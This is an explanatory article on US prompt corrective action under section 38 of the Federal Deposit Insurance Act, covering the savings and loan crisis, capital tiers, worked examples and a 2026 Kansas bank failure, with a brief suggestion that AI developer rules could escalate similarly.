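# Prompt corrective action in banking and its lessons for escalating AI duties

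## What problem was prompt corrective action meant to solve?

Prompt corrective action is a system in US banking law that ties what regulators must do about a bank to how much capital the bank has. Congress created it in 1991, after a decade in which regulators had left hundreds of insolvent lenders open at great cost to taxpayers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act added it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act as section 38. Regulators sort banks into five tiers by capital, and the law requires harsher measures at each lower tier, ending in closure. Rules for AI developers could work similarly, with duties that grow as a system crosses warning thresholds.

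### Capital, deposit insurance and the incentive to gamble

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. If a bank holds loans and securities worth $100 million and owes its depositors $92 million, its capital is $8 million. When borrowers default, the assets lose value but the bank still owes depositors $92 million, so the loss comes out of the owners' share first.

| $ millions | Healthy bank | After a loss of 5 | After a loss of 12 |
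|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | −4 |

In the last column the bank is insolvent because its assets are worth less than its debts. Somebody other than the owners has to bear the remaining $4 million of the loss.

Without insurance, depositors can lose money when a bank fails, so they have good reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. But a rush of withdrawals can bring down even a sound bank, since no bank can turn long-term loans into cash overnight. Congress set up federal deposit insurance in the 1930s to stop such runs. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, now guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The guarantee keeps depositors calm, but it also removes most of their reason to care what the bank does with their money. A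 bank close to failure can keep attracting deposits by offering a slightly higher interest rate.

Now suppose a bank has nearly run out of capital, with $100 million of assets, $99 million of deposits and $1 million belonging to the owners. Its managers can put $20 million of the assets into a speculative building project with an even chance of returning $28 million or $4 million. The average return is $16 million, so the project loses $4 million on average, and anyone investing only their own money would reject it. But the bank's owners gain from it on average. If the project succeeds, assets rise to $108 million and the owners' stake grows from $1 million to $9 million. If it fails, assets fall to $84 million, the owners lose their $1 million, and the insurer must cover the $15 million shortfall. On average, the owners end up with $4.5 million and the insurer pays out $7.5 million.

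If the bank had started with $20 million of capital and $80 million of deposits, the owners would have borne the whole loss in the bad case and would have turned the project down. Capital absorbs losses and also gives owners a reason to avoid bad risks. That reason weakens as the capital runs out, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### Supervisors, ratings and receivership

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. Examiners from these agencies read loan files, question managers and score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.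 The initials give the CAMELS rating its name. A bank with an overall rating of 4 or 5 counts as a problem bank. Supervisors can then try to persuade the bank privately or issue a binding formal order, such as a cease-and-desist order.

When a bank fails, its chartering authority usually closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC then pays the insured depositors, often by arranging for a healthy bank to take over their accounts, and sells the failed bank's assets. If the sales bring in less than the FDIC has paid out, the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks finance mainly through premiums, covers the gap. The owners normally lose their whole investment. Closing a bank while it still has a little capital may therefore cost the fund almost nothing, but waiting exposes the fund to losses from what the managers do in the meantime.

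Waiting of this kind has a name. Forbearance is a regulator's choice to delay or soften action against a bank that breaches its requirements.

### The savings and loan crisis

The major American case of forbearance involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings deposits and lent the money out as home mortgages. Thrifts had their own regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also oversaw their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

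The thrifts' business depended on short-term interest rates staying below the rates on their old fixed-rate mortgages, but in the early 1980s short-term rates rose above them. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives the rate on three-month Treasury bills as 6.49 percent in January 1980 and 16.30 percent in May 1981. Thrifts had to pay depositors close to the new rates while their borrowers kept paying the old ones. The industry's tangible capital (capital without goodwill and other intangibles) fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s. The table below uses the chapter's figures for every second year to show what happened to the insolvent thrifts that the Board left open.

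| End of year | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets ($ billions) | FSLIC reserves ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 1982 | 415 | 220.0 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 360.2 | 5.6 |
| 1986 | 672 | 343.1 | −6.3 |
| 1988 | 508 | 297.3 | −75.0 |

The Board first responded by lowering the capital requirement, from 5 percent to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. It also changed how thrifts counted capital. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognized part as an asset.

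Mergers produced still more capital on paper. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that owed depositors $100,000 and held a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000. The buyer could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as many as 40 years. Goodwill at thrifts rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67 percent of the industry's regulatory capital.

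These accounting rules later limited the Board's own ability to act, because its enforcement powers depended on the figures the rules produced. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent by the Board's measure, while 695 were insolvent by tangible capital. Any system that makes action depend on a measured level can fail this way, because a regulator that wants to avoid acting can change the measure.

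Thrifts with little or no capital then gambled, roughly as their incentives would predict. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had let them make riskier loans, and the 1980 law had also raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Thrift assets grew by 56 percent between 1982 and 1985, more than twice the pace at banks. Much of the new lending went to property developers, on terms that hid trouble. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might get a loan of $1.28 million. The thrift paid itself the fee and all the interest out of that loan, so it could report income before the developer had repaid anything.

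Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. It paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks on large certificates of deposit, which supplied over 90 percent of its funding when it failed in March 1984. The Board restricted growth at undercapitalized thrifts only after that failure. Even then, it let many insolvent thrifts keep operating, including more than 100 of the worst-run, which it put into a program between 1985 and 1988 that replaced their managers.

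In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut of the FDIC count 1,043 thrifts, with $519 billion in assets, that failed between 1986 and 1995. They put the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion and the thrift industry the rest. Other estimates differ, mostly because they cover different years. Thomson attributes only about a tenth of the cost of dealing with the insolvent thrifts to fraud, though fraud got much of the press coverage.

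### How much did delay add?

The seemingly strongest evidence against forbearance comes from a national commission that investigated the crisis. It estimated in 1993 that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, compared with an eventual cost of about $160 billion. The sixfold difference is too simple a measure of what delay cost, because the lower figure covers only thrifts that were already insolvent on their books and assumes that their debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. Edward Kane, an economist at Boston College, put FSLIC's shortfall at $100 billion as early as 1982, as Thomson reports, and a former chairman of the Bank Board later endorsed the figure. If Kane was right, much of the eventual loss already existed when regulators began delaying closures.

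Studies that follow particular thrifts are a better guide. Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts that regulators closed in the 1980s or planned to close in 1991, and found that late closure had cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars. Kane and Yu (1994) point out in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* that a sample of failed thrifts leaves out those that used the extra time to recover, and so overstates the cost of delay.

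DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided that problem by tracking every one of 952 thrifts that had missed their capital standards at the end of 1979 and were still independent a year later. By July 1992 regulators had closed 362. In present value, closing those 362 late cost more than twice what it would have cost to deal with all 952 in 1980. Another study in Kane and Yu's survey followed 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982 under ordinary accounting rules. Five years later 92 had closed or merged, 77 were still insolvent and open, and 68 had regained solvency, some by raising outside money, which a stricter regulator would have demanded anyway.

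George Benston and Mike Carhill dissented. They studied thrift reports from 1985 to 1989 and concluded that forbearance had, in hindsight, saved taxpayers money, chiefly because many troubled thrifts had chosen not to take wild risks. Kane and Yu used the same reports but estimated market values, and found that the cost of delay rose on average, though not in every year. The FDIC gave some forbearance to mutual savings banks in the same years, but it limited their growth and allowed fewer accounting tricks, and the later failures among them cost far less. There is fairly strong evidence that leaving insolvent thrifts open and free to grow was expensive, but weaker evidence against giving a troubled bank time under tight restrictions.

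Insolvent thrifts also harmed healthy lenders. In Texas, they bid so hard for deposits that by 1987 sound banks and thrifts had to pay about half a percentage point more interest than those elsewhere, which pushed some of the weaker ones towards insolvency.

### Why regulators waited

In 1982 there was some reason to hope that insolvent thrifts would recover. High interest rates had caused the losses, many officials thought the insolvencies existed only on paper, and rates did come down. But Thomson explains that a thrift never gets back all that it lost when rates rose. It is stuck with its old mortgages when rates rise, and homeowners refinance when they fall.

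Officials also had career reasons to delay closing thrifts. Kane argues that regulators answer to politicians and to the industry as well as to taxpayers, and Kane and Yu add that keeping losses off FSLIC's books protected the reputations of the people in charge. Closing hundreds of thrifts meant announcing a disaster that might otherwise not become visible until the officials had left their jobs. This theory about their motives is hard to prove. In a 1991 report, the Treasury judged it difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether regulators had held back improperly.

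Political pressure is easier to document. The FDIC's history describes a cabinet council under Treasury Secretary Donald Regan that firmly opposed spending cash on the thrifts. The Treasury and the White House budget office pressed the Bank Board to prop them up with FSLIC promissory notes, which did not immediately add to the federal deficit. When the Board began trying in 1984 to restrain the fastest-growing thrifts, the industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought it. The Board was poorly equipped to resist. Through 1984 it generally had no more than five enforcement lawyers, and that year it paid its examiners about a quarter less than the FDIC paid its own.

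Above all, FSLIC did not have the money to pay depositors at all the insolvent thrifts, so an order to close them would have achieved little. Its reserves at the end of 1982 were $6.3 billion, about a quarter of the commission's low estimate of the cost of closing them. Thomson, a stern critic of forbearance, concedes that regulators could not have acted against large numbers of thrifts even if they had wanted to. Congress let FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion in 1987 and provided $50 billion in the 1989 law that abolished it.

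### From proposal to law

By then commercial banks were failing too. Between 1980 and 1990 the FDIC closed or assisted 1,315 of them at a cost of about $26 billion, according to *Lessons Learned and a Framework for Monitoring Emerging Risks and Regulatory Response* (2015), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The solvency of the bank insurance fund was in doubt for the first time since the FDIC's founding.

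In 1988 Benston, who would later find that thrift forbearance had cost little, and George Kaufman of Loyola University Chicago had already proposed a solution, which became known as structured early intervention and resolution. Regulators would measure capital at market value and announce several capital levels in advance. As a bank's capital fell through these levels, the sanctions would grow heavier and the regulator would have less freedom to withhold them. At the lowest level, which the two economists set above zero, the regulator would have to take the bank over and sell, merge or liquidate it. If the regulator acts while assets still cover debts, the owners bear the loss and the insurer loses little, barring fraud or a sudden collapse in values. Owners who know the sanctions in advance also have reason to add capital sooner.

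The 1989 law had required the Treasury and GAO to study deposit insurance. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, 2011), the Treasury's February 1991 report recommended capital "zones" with progressively heavier sanctions, which it called "prompt corrective action". The Treasury also warned that reported capital and examiners' ratings sometimes made a bank look healthier than it was until shortly before it failed, which would limit what early action could save.

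In a 1991 report on enforcement, GAO examined how regulators had handled 72 banks that were having difficulty meeting minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. Examiners had often found the underlying trouble, such as careless lending or weak management, more than a year before capital fell short. Regulators then preferred to reason with the bank, which often didn't work. Outcomes were better where they had used the most forceful measure available. GAO wanted Congress to create "tripwires" that would require regulators to act. It wanted unsafe practices to trigger the earliest ones, even at banks that still looked healthy, because by the time capital fell below the minimum it was often too late to do much.

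The regulators objected that tripwires would constrain their judgment and that nobody could quantify things like management quality. GAO answered that its plan would reduce their discretion without eliminating it, and that the agencies could find measures for every part of a bank's operations, including management.

The Act became law on December 19, 1991. Section 38 states its purpose as resolving the problems of insured institutions "at the least possible long-term loss" to the insurance fund. This goal is narrower than preventing failures, because a bank that closes early and costs the fund nothing counts as a success. Congress gave GAO only part of what it had asked for. The mandatory steps in section 38 depend mainly on capital. Congress put the unsafe practices that GAO had wanted to catch first into a companion provision, section 39. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework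 Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) describes section 39 as allowing regulators to act when a bank falls short of standards for management, asset quality or earnings.

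## What must happen at each capital tier?

Section 38, codified in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, names five tiers: well capitalized, adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized. Congress wrote the consequences of each tier into the statute but left regulators to set most of the capital thresholds. An undercapitalized bank falls below any required minimum, and a significantly undercapitalized bank falls significantly below one. Regulators must use both a leverage limit and a risk-based requirement, and they can add other measures of capital.

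Each agency therefore has its own regulation, but the main thresholds are the same. The figures below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulation for national banks and federal thrifts, including amendments up to June 2026.

### The thresholds

Every ratio divides some form of capital by some measure of assets. The strictest form of capital is common equity Tier 1, which is roughly the money ordinary shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. Tier 1 capital adds some kinds of preferred stock that the bank never has to repay. Total capital also includes weaker forms, such as long-term subordinated debt, whose holders are paid after the other creditors if the bank fails.

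Three of the ratios use risk-weighted assets, which weight each asset by regulators' estimate of its risk. In 1991, Congress told regulators to give certain loans on apartment buildings a 50 percent risk weight, so a $10 million loan of this type adds only $5 million to risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets, without risk weights. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, which counts certain exposures that don't appear on the balance sheet. Regulators use both kinds of ratio because the risk weights may be wrong and a leverage ratio treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike.

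The last measure, tangible equity, is used only for the bottom tier. It equals Tier 1 capital plus any perpetual preferred stock not included in Tier 1.

| Ratio (percent) | Well capitalized | Adequately capitalized | Undercapitalized | Significantly undercapitalized | Critically undercapitalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | 10 or more | 8 or more | below 8 | below 6 | – |
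| Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | 8 or more | 6 or more | below 6 | below 4 | – |
| Common equity Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | 6.5 or more | 4.5 or more | below 4.5 | below 3 | – |
| Leverage ratio | 5 or more | 4 or more | below 4 | below 3 | – |
| Supplementary leverage ratio (largest banks only) | – | 3 or more | below 3 | – | – |
| Tangible equity to total assets | – | – | – | – | 2 or less |

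A bank must pass every test in a column to count as well or adequately capitalized, and failing any one test puts it in a lower tier. To be well capitalized, it must also be free of any order or written agreement that requires it to maintain a specific level of capital. A bank subject to one counts as adequately capitalized at best, however high its ratios.

The original thresholds, which the FDIC (1992) announced that September, were slightly easier to meet. They did not include common equity Tier 1, and the three Tier 1 risk-based thresholds were 6, 4 and 3 percent, compared with 8, 6 and 4 percent now. The other thresholds were the same, except that under the FDIC's *Capital Maintenance* (1985), as later amended, a bank with the best overall examination rating and no significant growth could meet the minimum with a leverage ratio of 3 percent. Regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds in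 a 2013 overhaul of the capital rules that followed the financial crisis, and the new tiers took effect in 2015. A bank with a Tier 1 risk-based ratio of 5 percent could have been adequately capitalized in 1992 but would be undercapitalized today.

The threshold for the bottom tier has stayed at 2 percent. Congress gave regulators a numerical range only for this tier. The threshold must be at least 2 percent of total assets and, above that floor, no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio. That minimum is 4 percent, so regulators could set the threshold as high as 2.6 percent. They chose the lowest figure the law allows, so a bank can lose more of its capital before the closure rules apply. The law also lets them add a risk-based test for this tier, but the current regulation doesn't have one.

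Few banks were in the lower tiers when the system began. The FDIC estimated from reports for June 1992 that about 98 percent of the 12,000 insured banks and 90 percent of the 2,000 insured thrifts had enough capital for the top two tiers. The rest had combined assets of about $228 billion. The FDIC's chairman, Andrew Hove, expected the law to make some failing banks close earlier, but hoped the threat of sanctions would get many other weak banks to fix their own problems.

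The five tiers can also be based on a measure other than capital. For insured branches of foreign banks, regulators compare certain eligible assets with what the branch owes to outsiders. A branch needs eligible assets worth at least 108 percent of those debts to be well capitalized, and it is critically undercapitalized if the assets fall below 102 percent.

### Leverage changes in 2025 and 2026

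Two recent changes made it easier for some banks to count as well capitalized, though neither altered the 4 and 5 percent thresholds for the ordinary leverage ratio.

The first concerns banks in the largest US banking groups, which regulators call global systemically important. These banks used to need a supplementary leverage ratio of 6 percent to be well capitalized. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) dropped that test from April 1, 2026, and let banks adopt the change from January. These banks must now hold a buffer on top of the 3 percent minimum. The buffer depends on a surcharge that regulators calculate for the parent company, and it can't exceed 1 percent (OCC, 2025).

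A bank that draws on its buffer faces limits on payouts but keeps its tier. Before the change, one of these banks would have lost its well-capitalized status with a supplementary ratio of 5 percent. Now it can keep that status at 3.2 percent if it passes the other tests. The regulators argued that a leverage requirement should be a backstop. If it regularly determines how much capital a bank needs, the bank can swap a safe asset for a riskier one without holding more capital, and it has less reason to trade low-return assets such as Treasury securities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) describes the buffer as an "early warning" mechanism, which for this ratio now sits outside the five tiers.

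The second change is for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Since 2020 such a bank has been able to skip the risk-based calculations if its leverage ratio is high enough and its trading and off-balance-sheet business is small. Regulators then treat it as having met all the ratios for the top tier. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) lowered the threshold that the leverage ratio must exceed from 9 percent to 8 percent on July 1, 2026, the lowest level the 2018 law behind the scheme allows.

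A bank that stops meeting the conditions can now stay in the scheme for four quarters, up from two, with a limit of eight quarters in any five years. After that it must calculate the ordinary ratios. The agencies estimated that 95 percent of community banking organizations would qualify at 8 percent, up from 84 percent. But only 48 percent of those eligible had opted in by mid-2025, and most of them held far more capital than the scheme required. Broader changes to the capital rules were still out for public comment when the agencies adopted this one, according to American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks*.

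### One bank, three losses

Suppose a bank has total assets of $1,000 million and risk-weighted assets of $700 million. It has $60 million of Tier 1 capital, all common equity, and $12 million of long-term subordinated debt, which brings its total capital to $72 million. It then loses $18 million, $13 million and $11 million in turn. Each loss reduces its total assets and capital by the same amount.

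To keep the arithmetic simple, risk-weighted assets stay at $700 million and the leverage ratio uses current assets instead of a quarterly average. The bank has no preferred stock, so its tangible equity equals its Tier 1 capital.

| $ millions, then percent | Start | After losing 18 | After losing 13 more | After losing 11 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1,000 | 982 | 969 | 958 |
| Tier 1 capital | 60 | 42 | 29 | 18 |
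| Total capital | 72 | 54 | 41 | 30 |
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | 10.29% | 7.71% | 5.86% | 4.29% |
| Tier 1 (and common equity Tier 1) to risk-weighted assets | 8.57% | 6.00% | 4.14% | 2.57% |
| Leverage (and tangible equity to total assets) | 6.00% | 4.28% | 2.99% | 1.88% |
| Tier | Well capitalized | Undercapitalized | Significantly undercapitalized | Critically undercapitalized |

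The first loss takes the bank from the top tier to the third because its total capital falls to 54/700, or 7.71 percent of risk-weighted assets, below the 8 percent minimum. It still passes every other test for adequate capital. The second loss takes it to the fourth tier because its total capital (5.86 percent against 6) and leverage ratio (2.99 percent against 3) are both too low. Its Tier 1 risk-based ratio of 4.14 percent would, on its own, have left it in the third tier. After the third loss, only the tangible equity ratio matters, and it is 18/958, or 1.88 percent.

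The 1992 thresholds would have put this bank in the same tier at every step. It loses $42 million, or 4.2 percent of its starting assets, and reaches the bottom tier with $18 million of equity still on its books. If the books are right, closing it then would cost the insurance fund little or nothing.

### How a bank learns its tier

A bank legally enters a capital tier when it has notice that it is in that tier, which can be some time after the loss that lowered its capital. Three events count as notice, and the most recent one determines the tier.

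A bank usually gets notice of its capital tier through the Call Report, the detailed financial statement that every bank files each quarter. The notice takes effect on the date the report is due, normally 30 days after the quarter ends, so a bank can't put off a lower tier by filing late. A bank also has notice when its regulator delivers a final examination report. Examiners may decide that loans are worth less than the bank's books show, which forces the bank to recognize a loss and lowers its capital. Finally, the regulator can write to the bank about its tier.

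If something happens between these dates that would put a bank in a lower tier, the bank has 15 calendar days to tell its regulator in writing. The regulator then decides whether to change the tier and informs the bank. Suppose the bank in the example loses its $18 million on February 10. It must report the loss by February 25, and the regulator can move it to the third tier at once. If the regulator does nothing, the bank gets notice when its first-quarter report falls due on April 30.

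These requirements depend on figures that may lag behind the bank's real condition, as the Treasury warned in 1991. On-site examinations are less frequent than Call Reports, typically once every 12 months, or every 18 months for banks that qualify. A new interagency rule could move nearly 200 more banks to the 18-month cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

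A bank may not mention its capital tier in advertising unless the regulator permits it or another law requires it.

### Well capitalized and adequately capitalized banks

Some restrictions in section 38 apply to every insured bank. A bank may not pay a dividend, buy back its own shares, make any similar payment to its owners, or pay a management fee to whoever controls it if doing so would leave it undercapitalized. Dividends paid in new shares are exempt because no money leaves the bank. The regulator can also allow a buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock or debt at the same time and ends up in better financial condition.

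At the start of the example, the bank could pay out at most $16 million under this provision. That would reduce its total capital to $56 million, exactly 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. In practice it would meet limits sooner, because a separate buffer in the capital rules restricts payouts as a bank nears its minimums.

Section 38 adds no further automatic duties for an adequately capitalized bank. The main practical difference between the top two tiers comes from section 29 of the same Act. According to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a bank that is no longer well capitalized faces limits on the interest rates it can offer and on brokered deposits, which come through middlemen who place customers' money at many banks. Losing the top tier can be serious for a bank that depends on such deposits. Regulators can also treat a bank in either tier as if it were one tier lower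 because of poor management or other problems unrelated to capital.

### Undercapitalized banks

The first loss in the example triggers a larger group of duties. They start as soon as the bank has notice, without an order from the regulator.

The bank must stop making payments to its owners and paying management fees to its controlling company, since it is already below a capital minimum. Its average total assets in one quarter may not exceed the previous quarter's average unless the regulator has accepted its recovery plan, the growth fits that plan, and its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough for it to become adequately capitalized within a reasonable time. This limit would have prevented the insolvent thrifts of the early 1980s from trying to grow their way out of trouble with insured deposits. The bank also needs approval before it buys another company, opens a branch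 or enters a new line of business.

The bank generally has 45 days to file its recovery plan, called a capital restoration plan. The plan must explain how the bank will become adequately capitalized, how much capital it will have in each year of the plan, what activities it will engage in and how it will comply with the restrictions. The regulator generally has 60 days to decide. It may accept the plan only if the assumptions are realistic, the plan is likely to succeed, and the bank would not appreciably increase its risks. Without the last condition, a bank might propose a plan that works only if a large gamble pays off. The regulator must send the FDIC a copy within 45 days of accepting the plan.

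Every company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan until it has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. Owners of a failing company can normally lose only what they have invested, but this guarantee can make a parent company liable for more. If several companies control the bank, the regulator can demand the full amount from any of them.

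The guarantee has a ceiling, which is the smaller of two amounts:

- 5 percent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized
- the amount it would take to meet the capital standards when the bank first fails to comply with the plan

In the example, the first amount is 5 percent of $982 million, or $49.1 million. The second depends on when the bank breaks the plan. Right after the first loss, the bank needs $2 million to raise its total capital from $54 million to the required $56 million. If it first breaks the plan after the second loss, it needs $15 million, and the parent is liable for that amount. The guarantee is therefore worth more to the insurer the longer the bank keeps to the plan while its losses grow, provided the parent still has the money.

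In this tier, the regulator must monitor the bank closely, check that it complies with the plan and the restrictions, and periodically review whether they are working. It may also impose any of the next tier's measures if it finds them necessary.

### Significantly undercapitalized banks

A bank can enter the fourth tier through its capital ratios, as the example bank does after its second loss. An undercapitalized bank also faces the fourth tier's rules if it fails to file an acceptable plan in time or to carry out an important part of it. Under the OCC regulation, those rules apply as soon as the regulator notifies the bank that it has rejected the plan, and they last until it approves a new one. The rules also apply if the plan lacks the parent's guarantee, so a parent that refuses to give one exposes its bank to much harsher treatment even if the bank's capital has not fallen any further.

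All the duties of the third tier continue, and a limit on executive pay starts automatically. The bank needs written approval from the regulator before it pays a senior executive a bonus or raises the executive's pay above its average for the 12 months before the bank became undercapitalized. The regulator cannot give that approval if the bank has not submitted an acceptable plan.

In this tier the regulator has to intervene. It must take at least one of the following actions:

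- order the bank to sell enough shares or debt to become adequately capitalized or, if there are already legal grounds for a takeover by the authorities, to merge or accept a buyer
- tighten the rules on its dealings with affiliated companies
- hold its deposit rates to those prevailing in its region
- limit its growth further, or make it shrink
- make it reduce or end activities that carry excessive risk
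- order a new election for the board, dismiss directors or senior executives, or make the bank hire qualified ones
- stop it from taking deposits from other banks that use its services
- forbid its holding company to pay dividends without the Federal Reserve's approval
- make the bank sell a dangerous subsidiary, or make its parent sell a dangerous affiliate or the bank itself
- require some other action that would serve the purpose of section 38 better

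The regulator must take the first three actions unless it determines that they would not further the purpose of the section. The cap on deposit rates addresses a problem seen in Texas in the 1980s, when insolvent thrifts bid up deposit rates for everyone. If ordered to recapitalize after its second loss, the example bank would have to raise $15 million, including at least $13 million in Tier 1 capital.

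The regulator can dismiss only directors and executives who had held office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized, so it can't dismiss managers who arrived recently to rescue the bank. A dismissed director or executive has 10 days to ask for reinstatement and can get a hearing within 30 days of asking. The dismissed person must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

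The automatic duties apply without a directive, but the regulator must issue one to impose the others. Before doing so, it normally gives the bank written notice and at least 14 days to respond. If it thinks the matter is urgent, it can issue the directive immediately, and the bank must comply while it appeals. Courts can enforce a directive, and the regulator can fine both a bank that ignores it and the individuals responsible.

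The regulator may also impose some of the limits that normally apply only in the bottom tier.

### Critically undercapitalized banks

After the third loss, the FDIC gains control over much of what the example bank does, even though another agency may be its main supervisor. The bank needs the FDIC's written approval to:

- make any major transaction outside its usual business
- lend for a highly leveraged deal, such as a buyout financed mostly with debt
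- change its charter or bylaws, unless the law requires it
- make a material change in its accounting methods
- enter into certain transactions with affiliates
- pay excessive salaries or bonuses
- pay interest on new or renewed funding at rates that would push its average funding cost well above local deposit rates

Requiring approval for accounting changes makes it harder for a failing bank to improve its position on paper, as many thrifts did, but it wouldn't stop a regulator from changing the accounting rules for everyone.

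The bank must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt 60 days after it becomes critically undercapitalized. The holders of the example bank's $12 million of such debt agreed to be repaid only after depositors. If the bank could repay them in its last months, they would recover their money in full and leave the insurer with a larger loss. The unpaid interest keeps accruing, and the FDIC can make exceptions in some cases.

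The regulator then has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or, if the FDIC agrees, into conservatorship, in which an official takes over the bank and keeps it running. It can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better. Such a decision expires after at most 90 days, when the regulator must renew it or appoint a receiver or conservator.

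The regulator must also appoint a receiver if the bank is critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the tier. The only exception is if the bank meets a list of conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

The table shows when these deadlines would fall for a bank that drops straight into the bottom tier and has notice of it on April 30, 2027.

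| Time allowed | What must happen | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (generally) | Bank files its capital restoration plan | June 14, 2027 |
| 60 days | Payments on subordinated debt stop | June 29, 2027 |
| 90 days | Regulator appoints a receiver or conservator, or documents an alternative | July 29, 2027 |
| 60 days after the plan arrives (generally) | Regulator accepts or rejects the plan | August 13, 2027 |
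| 180 days | Regulator renews the alternative or appoints a receiver or conservator | October 27, 2027 |
| 270 days | Test based on a calendar quarter's average becomes relevant | January 25, 2028 |

For a bank that falls this fast, the deadline for closing it comes before the deadline for judging its plan, so the plan matters most for a bank that spends some time in the third or fourth tier. The 270-day test uses an average over a whole quarter, so nobody could apply it to this bank before the spring of 2028, about a year after notice. Section 38 allows a critically undercapitalized bank to stay open that long only if the regulator and the FDIC keep agreeing in writing that it should.

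### A Kansas bank in 2026

Regulators can move much faster than these deadlines require. Small Business Bank, a single-office bank in Lenexa, Kansas, had been under one cease-and-desist order since September 2023 and another since November 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026) records that the bank was significantly undercapitalized as of June 18, 2026. The bank's board agreed to the directive, which took effect on June 29.

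The directive gave the bank 30 days to become adequately capitalized by raising equity, closing a sale or merger, or finding some other way. The bank also had to follow tighter rules on dealings with affiliates, and it needed permission to offer new depositors more than the going rate in its region. Section 38 presumes that a regulator will take these three actions. Within the same 30 days, the bank had to submit a plan for bringing the rates on its existing savings and checking accounts into line with the regional rate. The directive also repeated the automatic limits on dividends, executive pay and growth, and called for monthly progress reports.

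Kansas regulators closed the bank on July 17, before its 30 days were up, and appointed the FDIC as receiver, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Small Business Bank in Kansas closed by regulators* (2026). The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026) said continuing losses had made the bank critically undercapitalized. The closure came 29 days after the date of the Federal Reserve's finding, less than a third of the time section 38 allows for the bottom tier alone. Another Kansas bank took over the deposits, and customers could still write checks and use their cards over the weekend.

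Even so, the FDIC (2026) preliminarily estimated that the failure would cost the insurance fund $5.7 million, nearly 8 percent of the bank's reported assets. At the end of March, the bank had reported assets of $73 million and deposits of about $69 million, so on paper it had a cushion of up to $4 million. Losses after March may explain some of the gap, but the assets were probably also worth less than the books showed. Closing a bank when its capital falls to 2 percent of assets protects the fund only if the reported capital is accurate.

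If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, Section 38 also requires the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank to write a material loss review within six months, explaining what went wrong and how to prevent a recurrence. The Kansas failure cost far less. For smaller losses, the inspector general only has to report twice a year on why each bank went into receivership and whether anything unusual about it deserves a closer look.

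## How much discretion does the law leave to regulators?

Regulators closed the Kansas bank well before section 38 obliged them to. They can also act more slowly than the section's deadlines suggest, because many of its duties come with an exception, a choice of measures or a threshold that regulators set themselves.

### Four kinds of provision

Section 38, as it stands in the U.S. Code, contains four kinds of provision, which differ in whom they bind and how firmly.

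| Kind of provision | Example | What the regulator can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on the bank | A bank may not pay a cash dividend that would leave it undercapitalized | Nothing |
| Duty on the regulator | The regulator must closely monitor an undercapitalized bank | How closely, and by what means |
| Presumed action | The regulator must cap deposit rates at a significantly undercapitalized bank | To skip the cap, if it determines that the cap would not further the purpose of section 38 |
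| Optional power | The regulator may make an undercapitalized bank shrink | Whether shrinking is necessary |

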